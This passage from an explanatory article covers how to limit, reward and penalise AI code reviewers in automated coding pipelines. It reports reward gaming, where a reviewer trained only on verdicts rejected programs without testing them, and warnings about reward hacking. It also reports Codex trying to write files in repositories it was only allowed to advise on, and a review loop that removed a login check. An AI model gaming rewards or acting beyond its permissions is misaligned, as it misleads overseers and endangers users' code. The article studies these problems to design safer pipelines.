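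The limit would also be hard for current AI reviewers to meet. A quarter of the comments in Copilot's most precise tier did not point to a real issue. Google could switch off one faulty analyser and keep the other 30 or so, but a reviewer agent checks for many kinds of problem at once, and removing it would end all of those checks. If the limit applied separately to each type of finding, fewer checks would be lost. For example, a reviewer might still be used to report missing documentation after it was stopped from reporting logic errors.

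Small samples make any such limit unreliable. If 3 of a reviewer's first 20 findings are wrong, its measured error rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 38%. Regressions are rarer and take longer to measure. If 2% of applied findings break something, the first 100 still have a 13% chance of breaking nothing.

### Limiting what a reviewer can do

Xu and Chen tested a contract under which the reviewer can advise but can't edit the repository. After a coding agent finishes its answer, an agent from a different company reads it in a separate process and returns a critique. To check that reviewers couldn't make edits, they asked them to write files in ten disposable repositories. Claude had no tools for writing, and Codex tried to write in all five of its trials but failed each time, so none of the repositories changed.

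They also piloted the contract on 20 tasks. In eight, the reviewer made at least one point that would have substantially improved the answer, according to a Claude model that checked the claims against the source code. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 19% to 64%. The agents had to analyse code, not change it, so the pilot could not show whether advisory review reduces regressions. Xu also develops the software that runs the reviews.

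A restriction like this would have stopped the reviewer in Xiang and colleagues' experiment from directly replacing a working draft. But when a separate fixer handles the comments, advisory review protects the code only if the fixer can reject them.

Contrast Security recommends limits on how reviewers can affect one another's work. After its own loop removed the login check from an administrative endpoint, it proposed that no product or feature reviewer should be able to cause the removal of a security control. It suggests several ways to do this:

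- rank security findings above other findings with the same severity label;
- give the fixer a list of controls it must preserve;
- tell the fixer not to remove security controls in response to other kinds of findings;
- have a separate auditor scan each edit for deleted controls.

Contrast doesn't report testing any of these, or its proposal to bring in a person when reviewers can't agree. The closest test is of Chen and colleagues' gate, which protected security code but left some requested changes undone.

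Protecting security findings also protects the false ones. If a security reviewer wrongly demanded a login on the online shop's public product pages, the fixer would add it, and no other reviewer could have it removed. Someone still needs the power to overrule a security reviewer, and that person would need to see the reviewer's record.

A reviewer's influence can also depend on how often it is right. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, trained a coding model and a critic (a reviewer model) together. For each task, the coding model wrote eight programs, tests marked each one as passing or failing, and the critic scored them. The training system then adjusted the weight of the critic's scores according to how well they agreed with the tests:

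training signal = test signal + 0.5 × agreement × critic signal

Agreement between the critic's scores and the test results runs from −1 to 1. Scores unrelated to the results have no effect, and scores that tend to rank failing programs above passing ones count in reverse. Across six benchmarks, the coding model solved 48.3% of tasks, compared with 44.9% when trained without a critic. These are pass rates, so they don't show whether the critic raised fewer false alarms.

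### Rewarding a reviewer for the final result

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic this way, starting from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model. The critic commented on a program, the original Qwen model revised the program, and the critic earned a reward if the revision passed the tests.

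This reward has no separate penalty for false alarms. A critic that wrongly reports a bug in a working program gets no reward if the revision breaks the program, but loses no reward if the revision is harmless.

Xie and colleagues report fixes and regressions as shares of all problems. The table converts fixes to a share of wrong drafts and regressions to a share of working drafts, which are f and r in the earlier formula for the effect of a review pass.

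| Problems | Critic | Wrong drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Passed after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (7.9% passed before review) | Untrained | 2.5% | 23% | 8.4% |
| | Trained on example critiques | 3.8% | 38% | 8.4% |
| | Also trained with the reward | 5.1% | 11% | 11.8% |
| MBPP+ (77.8% passed before review) | Untrained | 15.7% | 4.5% | 77.8% |
| | Also trained with the reward | 11.0% | 1.8% | 78.8% |

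On both benchmarks, the rewarded critic led to less than half as many regressions as the untrained one. This is the most direct evidence that consequences for a reviewer can reduce regressions in the final code. The rewarded critic also led to more fixes on CodeContests, a set of difficult contest problems. It led to fewer fixes on the easier MBPP+ problems, but the pass rate still rose because most drafts already worked.

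The critic trained only on examples judged programs almost as accurately as the one trained with rewards, scoring 68.6 against 69.1 on a combined measure of precision and recall. But comments from the examples-only critic broke more than three times as many working programs, so testing only the verdicts would have missed most of the difference between the two critics.

The rewarded critic led to fewer regressions than the untrained one, even though it led to larger edits. Revised programs had an average similarity to the originals of 0.31 with the rewarded critic and 0.48 with the untrained one. On LiveCodeBench, more programs also timed out with the rewarded critic.

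The benefit did not always hold with a different fixer. When GPT-4o wrote and revised the programs, the rewarded critic again caused fewer regressions than the untrained critic on CodeContests, but on LiveCodeBench it caused slightly more regressions and led to fewer fixes. The models are also old, and the CodeContests regression rates are imprecise because so few drafts worked at the start.

A reviewer's reward can also depend on evidence, much like the rule that a reviewer must supply a failing test. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a reviewer called Arbiter on contest programs. If it rejected a program, it had to supply an input that made the program fail. Correctly accepting a program earned 1 point, but the verdict in a correct rejection earned only 0.05, and most of the remaining 0.95 depended on supplying an input that actually broke the program.

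An earlier version of the training rewarded only the verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model could score well by rejecting programs without testing them, and its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%. With the evidence-based reward, average accuracy on a benchmark where a third of the programs were correct rose from 71% to 87%.

Deng and colleagues also tried adding a penalty, but for the opposite mistake, accepting a faulty program. These counts follow from their results on 630 programs for harder problems:

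| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs accepted, out of 420 | 46 | 31 |
| Correct programs rejected, out of 210 | 49 | 78 |

The penalty helped catch 15 more faulty programs but also caused 29 more false alarms, and the researchers left it out of the final version. A penalty for false alarms would probably have the opposite effect, but they didn't test one.

Unlike contest problems, ordinary pull requests often lack tests that settle whether a program is correct. *Sphinx* (2026) warns that using an AI judge to score reviews invites reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without reviewing any better. It instead scores reviews against a checklist drawn from the code change and penalises excessive length. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) describes having another model edit the code after reading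 the comment, then giving a higher reward the closer the result is to the developer's real revision. This discourages comments that don't help with the revision, but an edit can closely resemble the developer's and still break the program.

### Will a penalised reviewer stay silent about real bugs?

A reviewer that never comments raises no false alarms and causes no regressions. Any penalty for false alarms therefore gives a reviewer a reason to report less, and some of the problems it leaves out will be real. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports that models which invented bugs more often were also more likely to catch real ones.

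More recent reviewers show a similar trade-off. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares several of them on 200 real pull requests with 1,505 expert-verified review comments. Recall is the share of those comments that a reviewer also made.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max | 7–8% | 23–29% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 13% |
| Codex | 28% | 5% |
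| OpenCodeReview, with various models | 25–38% | 12–20% |

The precision figures are probably too low, because a correct comment counts as wrong if it isn't on the experts' list. Codex was fairly precise but missed 95% of the listed issues. OpenCodeReview had similar or better precision and higher recall, so a reviewer doesn't have to comment as rarely as Codex to be precise. OpenCodeReview includes a filter that checks comments against only the proposed change and deletes those the change contradicts. The filter can't add comments. The reviewers differed in other ways too, so the results can't be attributed to the filter alone. The comparison also comes from OpenCodeReview's developers.

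When Trębacz and colleagues trained OpenAI's reviewer, they accepted a modest loss of recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A coding agent that applies review comments won't stop using the reviewer because of false alarms, but it may break the code by acting on one.

They also found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the change. Being able to run code isn't always enough, since the reviewers that Cuadron and Gupta tested could do so and were still barely better than chance.

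Another approach is to hold reviewers accountable for missed bugs too. In Xie and colleagues' training, a critic that approved a faulty program received no reward unless the revision happened to fix it. A team could do something similar by occasionally giving its reviewer a draft with a known bug and logging whether the reviewer catches the bug.

How cautious a reviewer should be depends on what each mistake costs. Trębacz and colleagues estimate the value of a comment as

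chance it is correct × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm.

If catching a bug saves ten hours, checking a comment takes one hour, and a false alarm wastes another four, a comment is worth posting when it is at least 36% likely to be correct. An agent that applies comments without checking them saves the hour of checking, but a false alarm then also wastes the time lost to any regressions it causes. A team would need its own log to estimate that time.

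The pipeline should probably apply this threshold itself and not describe the penalty in the reviewer's prompt. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four AI reviewers to estimate the chance that each of several hundred patches would fail its tests, and then to accept or reject it. In one prompt, they told the reviewers that both kinds of mistake were equally bad. In another, they told them that accepting a bad patch was ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, and gave the corresponding threshold for rejection. The estimates changed by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, even though the evidence about each patch was the same. Some of this was ordinary variation between runs, but the change was clearly larger than that for three of the four reviewers.

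With the ten-to-one prompt, all four reviewers incurred larger losses than they would have by rejecting every patch. Their losses fell when Kudum and colleagues applied the ten-to-one rule in code to the estimates from the equal-penalty prompt. The reviewers then accepted almost no patches, which is a poor result in itself but close to what such a steep penalty calls for. The experiment penalised accepting bad patches, so a prompt that warns a reviewer about false alarms might distort its estimates differently.

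The pipeline can withhold findings below the threshold from the fixer and save them for a person to look through when a bug turns up or before an important release. This would keep a record of some of the real bugs that a cautious reviewer would otherwise leave out, but only if the reviewer still reports uncertain findings, with an honest estimate of how likely each one is to be right.
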